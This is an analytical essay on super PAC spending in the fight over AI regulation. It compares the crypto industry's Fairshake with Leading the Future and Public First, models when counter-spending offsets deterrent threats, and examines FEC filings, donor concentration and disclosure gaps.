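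Galbraith later admitted that he had carried his idea "somewhat to the extreme", and even in 1952 he listed cases where countervailing power failed to appear. House builders, for example, stayed small and weak against their suppliers. In *Constructing Countervailing Power* (2021), the law professors Kate Andrias and Benjamin Sachs ask how the law could help it appear in politics. They use the term for mass-membership organisations of people without wealth, such as unions, tenants' associations and debtors' groups. These organisations pool small sums, tell officials what ordinary people think, and watch what the officials do. Researchers have found that where such organisations are active, policymakers' attention is less skewed towards the rich. But they are badly outspent. From 1998 to 2020, all American labour unions together spent $889 million on federal lobbying, while the US Chamber of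 Commerce alone spent $1.62 billion.

Public First's large donors are wealthy people opposing other wealthy people, so by that definition they aren't countervailing power. People in the AI dispute usually use the term more loosely, to include rich donors. Whether countervailing power in this looser sense helps democracy depends on how the threat it is meant to counter works.

### How Fairshake made politicians afraid

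Leading the Future modeled itself on the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign, which the super PAC Fairshake ran. Josh Vlasto helped found Leading the Future after serving as Fairshake's spokesman and media strategist, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025).

Fairshake had a huge amount of money for a single-issue group. Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending* (2024) reports that it had raised $202.9 million by the middle of 2024. More than half came directly from corporations, mainly the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple, and another $44 million came from the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The blogger Scott Alexander of *Astral Codex Ten* puts the total for the year at $260 million. He compares this with $87 million for AIPAC, the main pro-Israel group, and $20 million for a real estate group that usually comes next. Fairshake and its affiliates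 spent about $135 million in 2024 and kept much of the rest for the next election.

The crypto donors had few voters behind them. A Federal Reserve survey found that only about 7 percent of Americans held or used cryptocurrency in 2023. Fairshake relied instead on deterrent spending, which is meant to discourage politicians from opposing the donor. The group picks a critic and pays for ads about whatever voters in that district dislike most. If the critic loses, other politicians can see that opposing the group could lose them an election too.

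Katie Porter, a California congresswoman running for the Senate, was the best-known example. Fairshake reportedly expected her to ally with Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's leading crypto critic, and spent more than $10 million against her in the primary, according to FactCheck.org's *Fairshake* (2024). The ads didn't mention crypto. Porter came third, and Alexander accepts that she might have lost anyway, but the warning worked as long as other politicians believed the money had beaten her. A former Coinbase employee told the *New Yorker* that the aim was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive—reelection", as quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024).

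Sometimes the threat of spending may have been enough to sway a politician. Fairshake said it would spend in Montana's Senate race without saying on whose side. The Democratic incumbent, Jon Tester, had been sceptical of crypto but voted for legislation that the industry wanted. By August, Fairshake had announced a campaign against Sherrod Brown, a crypto critic in Ohio, but nothing further in Montana. Public Citizen presents Tester's vote as a sign that the strategy was working. That may be right, but Tester was also seeking re-election in a state that Trump had won, and had other reasons to break with his party.

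Brown chaired the Senate committee that oversees banking and wanted stronger rules for crypto. Sludge's *The crypto industry could decide the fate of the Senate* (2024) found in the filings that one of Fairshake's affiliates spent $40.1 million to help his opponent, nearly all of it in a single month. Brown lost. The network also rewarded its allies regardless of party. In Michigan, it spent more than $10 million supporting a Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, even though her Republican opponent had dropped his earlier hostility to Bitcoin.

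Public Citizen counted 42 primaries in which crypto super PACs had intervened by that summer, and the industry got the result it wanted in 36. That record looks better than it is, because the groups chose their races, and a group that backs likely winners will have a good record whether or not its ads move any votes. They mostly stayed out of Massachusetts, where a crypto advocate was challenging Warren. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, thinks they expected him to lose and didn't want to look weak.

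The 2026 results showed how fragile such a reputation can be. Brown ran again in Ohio and won, although crypto groups had put $40 million behind his opponent (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). By the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been decided, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). In those twelve races, the super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. A very good year for Democrats probably explains much of this. The groups could still boast of a long list of winners, because they had again backed many candidates in safe seats (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

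### The case for answering in kind

When Alexander wrote about Leading the Future in 2025, he expected the crypto method to work again "unless someone stops them", and he thought someone could. Americans spent about $5 billion on the 2018 elections, less than half of what they spent on almonds that year. That is so little by the standards of big business that one or two determined billionaires can distort national politics, but it doesn't take much more than that to oppose them.

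He didn't think the opposition had to come from billionaires. If a thousand people in the effective altruism movement each gave $7,000 directly to candidates, they would raise $7 million in hard money, which he thought buys more influence per dollar than super PAC money. AIPAC owes much of its strength to donors like these, who are fairly numerous, fairly well off and very committed. A thousand donors are a broader base than two billionaires, though people who can spare $7,000 for a politician are still far from typical voters.

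Daniel Eth made the fullest version of this argument in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, soon after news broke that Public First was being set up. He argues that a politician faces a difficult choice when voters want one thing and all the large donors want another. If there are large donors on both sides, she can go with the voters and still fund her campaign. Eth is confident that voters want AI regulated, so he expects the new money to help his side more than a neutral observer might guess.

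He also expects Public First to get more from each dollar, because the first ads introducing a candidate to voters do more good than later ads aimed at voters who already know her. A group with half the money can therefore have more than half the effect. He thinks the fight between the two super PACs will also help by drawing voters' attention to AI, since politicians follow public opinion more carefully when the public is watching. But the ads rarely mention AI, as Eth says, so the attention has to come from journalists, or from candidates such as Alex Bores, who told voters that Leading the Future was against him.

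Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, is one of the donors the argument describes. He told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he didn't want AI to repeat what crypto had done in 2024. He said it motivates him when politicians "feel like they can't say anything" for fear of a rich and ruthless opponent. Other safety donors gave Curi similar reasons. But Eliosoff is also trying to get particular laws passed. He gives to Democrats and Republicans who seem open to taking AI risks seriously and well placed to pass regulation. A donor who only wanted to counter such opponents would protect any legislator who faced them, whatever her views on AI, and would stop giving once the threat was gone.

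### A worked example

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows when offsetting works. Each number is in percentage points of the vote at a legislator's next election.

Suppose most of a legislator's constituents like an AI bill, and backing it would gain her 2 points. An industry group tells her that attack ads will follow if she backs it, and she expects them to lose her 4. Doing what her constituents want would now lose her 2 points overall, so she opposes the bill. Then a safety group promises to defend her if the attack comes, and she expects its help to win back 3 points. Backing the bill would now gain her 1 point, so she supports it, as she would have done if neither group existed.

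If her constituents dislike the bill, backing it costs her 2 points before any money arrives. The same threat and promise would leave her 3 points down, so she opposes the bill. Again she does what her constituents want, but this time the safety donors' promise makes no difference to her decision.

But if the safety donors are much richer than the industry and can offer her 7 points, she gains 1 point by backing a bill her constituents dislike.

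| | Constituents | Industry threat | Counter-pledge | Total | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular bill, no donors | +2 | 0 | 0 | +2 | For |
| Popular bill, threat only | +2 | −4 | 0 | −2 | Against |
| Popular bill, threat and pledge | +2 | −4 | +3 | +1 | For |
| Unpopular bill, threat and pledge | −2 | −4 | +3 | −3 | Against |
| Unpopular bill, larger pledge | −2 | −4 | +7 | +1 | For |

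Let *v* be the points the legislator gets from constituents for backing the bill, which is negative if they dislike it. Let *t* be the points she would lose from the industry's threat and *c* the points she would gain from the counter-pledge. She backs the bill when *v* − *t* + *c* is greater than zero. Without donors, she would back it when *v* is greater than zero. The two rules give the same answer if the difference between *t* and *c* is smaller than the size of *v*, or if the donors' net effect favors the choice her constituents prefer.

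So the pledge doesn't have to match the threat exactly. In this example, with any pledge between 2 and 6 points, constituents decide both the popular and the unpopular bill. The industry can block the popular bill if the pledge is below 2 points, and the safety donors can push through the unpopular one if it is above 6.

That margin shrinks when voters aren't paying attention. If the bill is worth only half a point to her either way, the pledge must be worth between 3.5 and 4.5 points, and no donor can set its value that precisely. Deterrent spending is therefore hardest to offset where it works best, on subjects that few voters follow, such as crypto in 2024.

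What triggers the help also matters. If the safety group offered its 3 points whether or not the industry attacked, the legislator would gain a point by backing the unpopular bill in a race that the industry ignored. Brad Carson's promise to enter competitive races where Leading the Future spends is closer to the right kind, because the industry's spending triggers it. But the legislator has to believe the promise before she votes, and a group with money in the bank is easier to believe than one that is still raising it. Alexander made a related argument for giving to Bores on the first day of his campaign, when many donations might reassure other politicians that safety supporters could compete.

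Eth's offsetting argument has trouble justifying all the spending he suggests. If a dollar from Public First does more than a dollar from Leading the Future (LTF), donors could cancel the threat by spending less than LTF. Eth considers this option but suggests that donors might do better to match the industry dollar for dollar and "blow LTF out of the water in terms of effectiveness". That would go beyond offsetting. Eth would probably answer that the extra influence pushes politicians towards the regulation that voters want. He would be right about a popular bill, but the same money would also be available to influence an unpopular one.

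### Objections to fighting money with money

A common complaint is that two opposing groups of wealthy donors still don't represent the public. They choose which causes get a campaign, and their money cancels out only where they disagree. Eth expects Leading the Future to fight people who oppose data centres, and he doesn't expect Public First to take the other side. In the example, a popular bill to restrict data centres would then face a threat worth 4 points, with nothing to offset it, and fail.

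Andrias and Sachs add that elite money tends to change the organisations it funds. They cite research by the political scientist Megan Ming Francis on the NAACP, which shifted its work from racial violence and labour rights towards education under the influence of a funder, the Garland Fund. The results were partly good, and the general evidence suggests that donors gain influence over such groups without controlling them completely. Groups funded by members' dues tend to be more accountable to their members, and they don't collapse when one rich backer loses their money. Alexander recalls that people linked to the crypto exchange FTX led the AI safety movement's political efforts in the early 2020s, and that most of that work collapsed when FTX failed.

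Defenders of safety donors can reply that no mass-membership organisation for AI is ready to use, and that a legislator under threat this year can't wait for one. That seems right, and it supports paying for the legislator's defence now. But it also suggests that donors who care about political equality should put some money into organisations that could eventually do without their money.

The safety donors' opponents can use the offsetting argument too. Curi notes that AI safety groups have had plenty of money for years, much of it from Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close ties to AI executives. Leading the Future's donors can cite this funding and the FTX episode to say that they are restoring the balance. Their claim is weaker than it sounds, because paying for research and advocacy is different from threatening a politician's seat. Still, if the argument depends on who spent first,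 both sides can choose a starting date that suits them.

Escalation is a more practical worry. If each side spends to stay slightly ahead, both will spend far more for the same result, and candidates neither side likes will find it harder to get noticed. Counter-donors can also start making threats themselves. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told Curi that the 2026 elections would test whether candidates who take AI industry money lose, and whether people clearly see the money as a central reason. Fairshake similarly wanted politicians to conclude that criticising crypto could lose them elections. Some Democrats complained that Guardrails Alliance's campaigns against members of their party could help elect Republicans who were less willing to regulate AI.

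But crypto's spending grew without an equally rich opponent to provoke it. The industry's super PACs spent about $135 million in 2024, and *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts its spending two years later at roughly $200 million. A credible opponent might even discourage spending, since an industry gains little from a threat that no longer frightens anyone. By October 2026, Curi reported, the groups favouring faster AI development had spent less than their opponents expected. She connects this with the growing unpopularity of AI money and the revolt inside OpenAI, so the safety donors should not get all the credit.

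The remaining argument is that it is futile for one side alone to stop spending. A donor who refuses to spend on principle doesn't make the system more equal, and in the example, the legislator goes back to opposing a bill that her constituents want. This argument is probably the safety donors' best reply to critics such as John O'Farrell, who dislikes both sides' spending. But it justifies spending only up to roughly the size of the threat, and only while the threat lasts. Anyone who uses it is also committed to supporting limits on both sides, including limits that would end her own influence. Money also isn't the only defence. Bores made the attacks on him part of his campaign, which costs very little if voters already distrust the attacker.

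### Why the public can't do the offsetting

Taxpayers or small donors could in principle offset a rich donor's money better than other rich people could, and lawmakers have tried to let them. In 2002, Congress passed the Millionaire's Amendment. It applied when a House candidate spent more than $350,000 of his own money, under a formula that also took account of his opponent's funds. The opponent could then accept gifts of up to three times the usual limit, which by 2008 meant $6,900 from each donor instead of $2,300. The opponent's party could also spend without limit in coordination with its candidate.

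Jack Davis, a wealthy businessman running for Congress in western New York, challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court struck it down 5–4 in *Davis v. FEC* (2008). The majority reasoned that the rule penalized Davis for using his right to spend on his own campaign, because each extra dollar could help his opponent raise more. As in *Buckley*, the Court also rejected the aim of making candidates' chances more equal. The dissenting justices replied that the rule had silenced nobody, since Davis could still spend as much as he liked.

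The more ambitious Arizona scheme, which the Court struck down in 2011, gave a public grant to candidates who agreed to give up private fundraising. If a privately funded opponent, or outside groups on that opponent's side, spent more than the grant, the state gave the publicly funded candidate roughly one extra dollar for each dollar above it, up to twice the original amount. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for another five-to-four majority in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett*, compared these extra payments with the rule in *Davis* and thought them worse in some ways. An outside group that wanted to speak about an election could avoid triggering money for the candidate it opposed only by changing its message or keeping quiet.

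Justice Elena Kagan's dissent argued that the scheme produced more speech and restricted none. She also explained that a state that sets one fixed grant has to guess how expensive each race will be. If it guesses too low, candidates won't join the scheme, and if it guesses too high, it wastes public money. The extra payments solve this problem because they depend on what the other side spends.

Carson's pledge works much like Arizona's payments, since in both cases an opponent's spending triggers money for the other candidate. The pledge is lawful because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private donors. American law therefore lets a wealthy person respond automatically to a super PAC's attack but doesn't let a state do so with taxpayers' money. Safety donors can reasonably point out that they didn't create this situation. But it leaves a candidate under attack with help only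 if some rich person happens to agree with her.

Governments can still fund campaigns in ways that don't depend on what opponents spend. New York City matches small donations to candidates for city office with up to eight dollars for every dollar, and Seattle sends residents vouchers to give to local candidates. These programmes would let the nurse support a candidate without using much of her own money, but neither can provide extra money at short notice to a candidate who faces a super PAC in the last week. Andrias and Sachs would rather the law helped poorer people's organisations collect dues. One model is a New York City law that requires fast-food employers to pass on workers' voluntary contributions to nonprofits that speak for them. The Supreme Court restricted this approach too when it ruled in 2018 that public employers can't make workers pay fees to a union they haven't joined.

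### Three earlier attempts

Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, set out to counter the National Rifle Association. In a 2013 House primary in Illinois, his super PAC spent more than $2 million against a candidate with a high rating from the NRA, and she lost. Bloomberg's ads, unlike Fairshake's, told voters what the dispute was about. The same year, he gave $350,000 to defend two Colorado state senators who faced recall after voting for stricter gun laws. Both lost their seats, even though their side had more money.

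The NRA had millions of members, many of whom voted on guns above everything else, so Bloomberg faced voters as well as money. In the example's terms, his donations could reduce *t* but couldn't do much about *v*. In 2014 he pledged $50 million to a new organisation, Everytown for Gun Safety, which combined his mayors' group with Moms Demand Action, a volunteer network founded by a mother in Indiana after the Sandy Hook school shooting. Everytown helped win a ballot measure on background checks in Washington state that year and another, very narrowly, in Nevada in 2016, though a similar measure failed in Maine that year. In 2019 it outspent the NRA in Virginia's legislative elections. Democrats took control and passed several gun laws. Bloomberg's record improved once he had volunteers as well as money, although the mass shootings of those years also changed many people's minds.

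Tom Steyer, a former hedge fund manager, tried to do the same for climate change in 2014, with less success. He planned to spend $50 million of his own money and raise another $50 million from other donors. They gave only a small part of that, and Steyer spent more than $70 million himself. His group, NextGen Climate, concentrated on seven races for senator or governor, and its candidates won three. Republicans did well across the country that year, so the losses don't prove that the money was useless. But most voters didn't choose a senator because of climate policy, and the campaign doesn't seem to have made politicians afraid to oppose it.

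Lessig's Mayday PAC, also in 2014, came closest to having the broad base that Andrias and Sachs have in mind. It raised around $11 million from tens of thousands of people, along with some wealthy technology investors. Only two of its eight candidates won, and both had been heavy favourites: North Carolina Republican Walter Jones and Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego. Ten years later, Gallego voted for the crypto industry's bill in the House, and Fairshake pledged $3 million to support his Senate campaign.

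## What campaign finance filings show about the donors and their disclosure

Mayday PAC had tens of thousands of donors, while Leading the Future got nearly all of its money from four people: Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman. Voters can't tell how broad Public First's support is, because most of the money for its election ads came through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

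In early April 2026, the light-regulation groups had spent $8.15 million on federal races and the safety groups, which wanted stricter rules, had spent $3.56 million, according to the tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI policy. The filings show that by election day the safety groups had together spent more than their opponents, though by a smaller margin than the tracker suggested.

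### How much each side spent

The tracker collects new FEC filings every six hours for a chosen list of committees with known ties to the AI industry, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*. On November 6 it showed $72.3 million in spending, which Gage breaks down into $27.9 million from the light-regulation side and $44.4 million from safety groups and from groups that oppose AI-industry money.

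Transformer's total of $27.9 million is almost certainly too low. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which uses the same federal filings, puts spending by Leading the Future's two party super PACs at $36.0 million through November 11. About $27.9 million of that supported candidates and $8.2 million opposed one, Alex Bores. Transformer's total matches the amount spent supporting candidates, so it appears to leave out the ads against Bores.

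Other evidence supports the higher number. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First another $1.1 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Their combined total was therefore $59.2 million. Public First had spent only $26.8 million by November 11, so Leading the Future must have spent at least $32.4 million by October 26.

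The $36.0 million excludes Building the Future, another super PAC in the network, which spent $2.51 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Including it brings the network's spending to about $38.5 million. Alliance for a Better Future, an allied conservative group, spent roughly $2 million on three other Senate races, according to Gage's figures.

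Beyond Public First's $26.8 million, at least $17.6 million of the $44.4 million came from its allies and from groups such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. If Transformer also left out attack ads on this side, the true total is higher than $44.4 million.

| Spending on federal races | Light regulation | Stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, November 6 | $27.9M | $44.4M |
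| PaidForPolitics, November 11 | $36.0M | $26.8M (Public First only) |
| With the missing groups and ads added | About $40.5M | $44.4M or more |

The groups that wanted stricter rules outspent their opponents by at least about $4 million, though perhaps by less than the $16.5 million that the tracker showed. Public First alone spent nearly $12 million less than Leading the Future. A legislator who feared an attack from Leading the Future would have cared mostly about this second comparison, because Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together concentrated on punishing candidates and did little to defend them.

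Published totals differ for several other reasons. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites Molly White's tracker, which puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Adding the missing $8.2 million to Transformer's total gives a similar figure, $80.5 million, but White chose her own list of groups, so the match may be partly luck.

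PaidForPolitics shows $62.8 million in spending by the two networks, and separately notes that the light-regulation groups gave $47.0 million to other political committees. Adding these figures to get $109.8 million would count much of the money twice, once when Leading the Future sends it to Think Big and again when Think Big buys an ad.

Curi reported in mid-October that the safety side alone, including individual donors as well as groups, had spent $48 million. The Campaign Legal Center's total of more than $180 million is what AI companies, executives and investors gave. Some of that money was still unspent after the election, and some could never legally go towards federal races.

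These totals mostly leave out Meta. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous website that should be read with some caution, lists two dormant Meta committees with $45 million and $20 million. It lists only $1.9 million in spending by the company, in Texas and Illinois. The totals also leave out most of what nonprofits do. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by the White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The group said it would spend $100 million, but most of that could not go to election campaigns.

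Reserves matter as much as spending if the aim is to frighten or reassure politicians. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future had $31.5 million in the bank at the end of June. Public First's three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, a fifteenth as much. "Outgunned" was a fair description of Public First based on what legislators could see that summer, but they couldn't see how much money its nonprofit had.

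### Where the money came from

Leading the Future started in August 2025, and early news reports put its funding at around $100 million. Its *FEC Form 3X* for that year shows receipts of $50.3 million. By June 2026 the network had raised $75.1 million, according to White's publication, Citation Needed. Gage lists $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, nearly all of that total. Donors of much smaller amounts include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway.

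Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, attributes a larger figure, $125 million, to FEC filings. But Transformer reported in April that the network claimed to have raised $125 million when its super PACs had disclosed $50 million. Koltai also found that Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million by the autumn, and Stan reports that it finished with just over $20 million. Together, those amounts fit receipts of $75 million far better than $125 million. Some of the gap is probably pledges, including the second $25 million that Brockman planned to give and then withdrew, and some could be gifts made directly to the network's nonprofit.

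Public First's money is harder to follow because donors can give in two ways. Most give to Public First Action, the nonprofit. The nonprofit announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million by then and gave another $20 million in July, so the nonprofit's total should be above $100 million. That is more than Leading the Future's filings show, although much of it is not available for elections.

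According to Koltai, the nonprofit passed $24.3 million to its three super PACs: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

Donors can also give directly to Public First PAC, under their own names. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment research until May, and Peter Lofgren, another Anthropic researcher, also gave to the network's super PACs. Between April and June, employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave Public First PAC a total of more than $2 million. The PAC forwarded nearly everything it raised to the network's other two super PACs.

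Two of Public First's allies have their own donors. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of Ripple, one of the crypto companies that paid for Fairshake, supports You Can Push Back. Dream NYC, which supported Bores, began with $50,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, and later raised money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. A government accountability group said that Dream NYC's close ties to the Bores campaign raised concerns about illegal coordination.

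Curi reports that Guardrails Alliance had raised a combined $11.7 million by mid-October through its super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Gage lists AI-industry employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, among the group's funders.

### How concentrated the funding is

Two simple measures show how far a group depends on a few people. One is the share of its money that comes from its three largest donors. The other is the "effective number of donors", which is one divided by the sum of the donors' squared shares:

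*N* = 1 ÷ (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …)

Here *s*₁ is the first donor's share of the total, *s*₂ the second donor's, and so on. If ten people give the same amount, each share is 0.1, the squares add up to 0.1, and *N* is 10. If one of the ten gives 91 percent and the others 1 percent each, *N* falls to about 1.2, because almost all the money comes from one person. Small donors hardly affect the result, so a group funded mostly by a billionaire has a low *N* even if many other people give $50.

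If the Brockmans count as one donor, Leading the Future's three largest donors each gave $25 million of its $75.1 million total, a share of 0.333. Together they supplied more than 99 percent of the money. Their squared shares add up to 3 × 0.333², or about 0.332, and dividing 1 by that sum gives an effective number of donors of 3.0.

The effective number of donors depends a little on who counts as one donor. If Greg and Anna Brockman count as two donors who each gave half of their $25 million, it rises to 3.6. If Andreessen and Horowitz count as one because they run the same firm, it falls to 1.8. On any of these counts, very few donors supply most of Leading the Future's money.

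Public First's three super PACs took in about $28.3 million, of which $24.3 million came from the nonprofit and roughly $4 million from named donors. The $4 million is estimated from the accounts of Public First PAC, which had paid out $4.4 million and had about $0.5 million left at the end of June. It had therefore taken in about $4.9 million, including $1 million from the nonprofit.

The filings list the nonprofit as a single donor, which gave 85.9 percent of the total (24.3 of 28.3). Amodei gave 3.5 percent and Cohen 1.8 percent, so the top three donors supplied 91 percent. The squares of their shares, expressed as decimals, add up to about 0.739, which makes the effective number of donors 1 ÷ 0.739, or 1.35.

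That number is too low if many people gave to the nonprofit. With thousands of small donors, the effective number for the super PACs could be more than 600. If one billionaire gave all $24.3 million, 1.35 would be right. The filings are consistent with both, so the concentration test can't be applied to the money that paid for most of Public First's election ads. A group that raises $20 million in ten days probably has some very large donors, but that's a guess about something disclosure is supposed to settle.

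The nonprofit's whole budget allows a narrower estimate. If it has raised $100 million and Anthropic gave $40 million, Anthropic's share is 0.4. The effective number of donors would then be 6.25 (1 ÷ 0.4²) if all the other gifts were tiny, or 1.9 (1 ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²)) if one person gave the other $60 million. The true number lies between these limits, and the upper one rises a little if the total is more than $100 million. Public First Action's donor base may therefore be about twice as broad as Leading the Future's, or narrower, but neither is broad.

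The $11.7 million figure for Guardrails Alliance covers both a super PAC and a nonprofit that need not name its donors, so the same problem arises. The group's union money also shows a weakness in the measure, which counts a teachers' union as one donor even though its money comes from many members who can vote out its leaders. Anthropic also counts as one donor, but its customers and most of its employees had no vote on the $40 million.

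### Public First's unnamed donors

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argued in April that this fits poorly with how the group raises money. Anthropic, the nonprofit's only publicly named donor, had barred it from using the gift in federal elections, yet the nonprofit had sent at least $5.5 million to super PACs. That money must have come from other donors, whose identities voters had no way to learn.

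The criticism is stronger now that the $5.5 million has grown to $24.3 million. About 86 percent of the money that reached Public First's super PACs has no named person behind it. Voters can't check whether the unnamed donors own shares in Anthropic or any other AI company, or whether they are foundations, founders or retired engineers with no financial interest.

Transformer's main donor is Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety groups, so the complaint didn't come from an opponent of AI safety. The article conceded that a secret donation is far less dangerous than secret AI development might be, but argued that disclosure in both cases lets outsiders check what powerful people are doing.

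Public First Action declined to discuss its donors "as a matter of general policy", in Transformer's words. Cohen told Transformer that routing gifts through a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard". He had given to the super PAC, under his own name, because the AI industry's spending worried him and he wanted to counteract as much of it as he could.

Cohen is right that the practice is common. A cluster of Democratic super PACs that spent heavily at the end of the 2026 campaign reported at least $26 million from a nonprofit formed only weeks earlier, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *New Democratic Dark-Money Group Draws Scrutiny* (2026). A watchdog has filed a federal complaint about that nonprofit. But calling the practice "standard" is a weak defence for a network that asks voters to see it as a check on standard industry behaviour, since Leading the Future could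 defend writing very large cheques in the same way.

Fear of retaliation would be a better defence. Curi notes that allies of President Trump have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism, so a donor with government business might have good reason to stay anonymous. But Public First Action hasn't offered that explanation, and Amodei, who has more to fear from the administration than most donors, gave $1 million under his own name. Dozens of less powerful people at AI companies have also given publicly.

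### The limits on Anthropic's gifts

When Anthropic gave Public First Action its first $20 million, newspapers including the Washington Post assumed that the money would pay for election ads. Neither the company nor the nonprofit corrected them. Anthropic didn't reveal until April that it had ruled this out, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Sledge reports that the company's gifts to the nonprofit, including the second $20 million, carry the condition that the money can't be used on elections.

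The silence helped Public First. Politicians thought a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars was ready to defend them, and other donors may have given because the group looked serious. Brad Carson had told the New York Times that his group had raised nearly $50 million. When Transformer later asked how much of the group's money could be spent on elections, a spokesman didn't answer. Talk of $100 million and $125 million helped Leading the Future in the same way, since a reputation for wealth deters people whether or not the money has arrived.

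The restriction keeps Anthropic's money from going to a super PAC or paying for an ad that asks people to vote for someone, but the money can still pay for ads that come close. Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because such ads don't tell anyone how to vote, the tax authorities don't necessarily count them as political activity.

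Anthropic can truthfully say that it didn't pay for the election ads, but its gifts to Public First Action probably helped make them possible. Under the usual interpretation of the tax rules, a 501(c)(4) must spend less than half its money on political activity. If Public First Action gives $24.3 million to super PACs, it therefore needs to spend more than $24.3 million on other things, such as lobbying and public education. Anthropic's $40 million would cover that by itself. Without Anthropic's gifts, the unnamed donors would have had to pay for that work too, or the nonprofit would have had to send less to its super PACs.

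Transformer suggested in April that the restriction might make Public First a "paper tiger". That was reasonable at the time, since Public First's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. They went on to spend nearly eight times as much without using Anthropic's gifts. Public First evidently had enough wealthy donors to pay for that spending, but most of them are unknown.

The contractor ban has affected the other side too. Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, couldn't give to Leading the Future directly, so a legally separate entity called Perplex AI gave $100,000 instead, a tiny part of the network's money. The arrangement follows the ban's wording much more closely than its purpose. Anthropic was more cautious because it restricted how the money could be used and didn't rely only on a second company's name.

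### What Leading the Future discloses and what it doesn't

Leading the Future does better on naming its donors. Anyone who looked up the super PAC behind the ads against Bores could trace the money to Leading the Future, and from there to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. Transformer credited the network for this but added that its transparency "only goes so far".

The network has its own nonprofit, Build American AI, which almost certainly has undisclosed donors. White says that moving money through it and several committees "obscures the original source of the funds". That seems too strong for the election ads, because the super PAC gives money to the nonprofit, whereas at Public First the nonprofit gives money to the super PACs. Build American AI hides who pays for some of the network's lobbying and issue ads, but in April Transformer found no sign that it was funding super PACs.

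Building the Future is a more serious exception. On December 1, the FEC data in Transformer's tracker still showed no donors for it, because its latest report stopped at September 30. By December, it had spent its $2.51 million and voters had chosen a senator. Post-election reports were due on December 3. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), from a pro-Trump super PAC outside the AI dispute, shows that these reports cover October 15 to November 23. A donor who gives a super PAC millions in the last three weeks of a campaign can therefore legally stay unknown until a month after the vote. Building the Future's money may well have come from the same few people, but voters in South Carolina had no filing that showed this.

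Leading the Future is also secretive about where its money goes. American Mission has reported spending $17.4 million through a new Delaware company called Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has reported spending $21.3 million through another, Lantern Production Consultants, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's analysis. The payments cover making ads, placing them and giving advice. In May the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint alleging that this breaks the rule that committees must disclose which consultants, pollsters and advertisers they pay.

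Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the centre, thinks the real vendors may not want their names in FEC reports. Leading the Future has defended its tactics as legal. The FEC can't rule on the matter for now because it has too few commissioners to act on complaints. Hiding vendors matters less to voters than hiding donors would. But consultants who work for both a candidate and a super PAC can pass inside information between them, and outsiders can't look for that without knowing who the consultants are.

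The Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it has stayed out of the midterms. Legally that is correct, but it is hard to treat the OpenAI president's $25 million as unconnected with OpenAI, since his job gives him both his interest in AI policy and much of the money. The same applies to Amodei's $1 million. Anthropic says that its employees "make their own political donations as private citizens". That is easy to believe of a researcher who gives $3,500, but less so of a chief executive who gives to the network his company already funds.

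| | Leading the Future network | Public First network | Guardrails Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | About $75M in filings by June; it claimed $125M | Over $80M by its own count, before Anthropic's second $20M | $11.7M by mid-October |
| Largest known sources | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, $25M each | Anthropic, $40M (not for federal elections); Amodei, $1M; Cohen, $0.5M | AI-industry employees and two unions |
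| Spent on federal races | About $38.5M | $26.8M | At least $1.2M |
| Share of top three donors | More than 99% | Unknown | Unknown |
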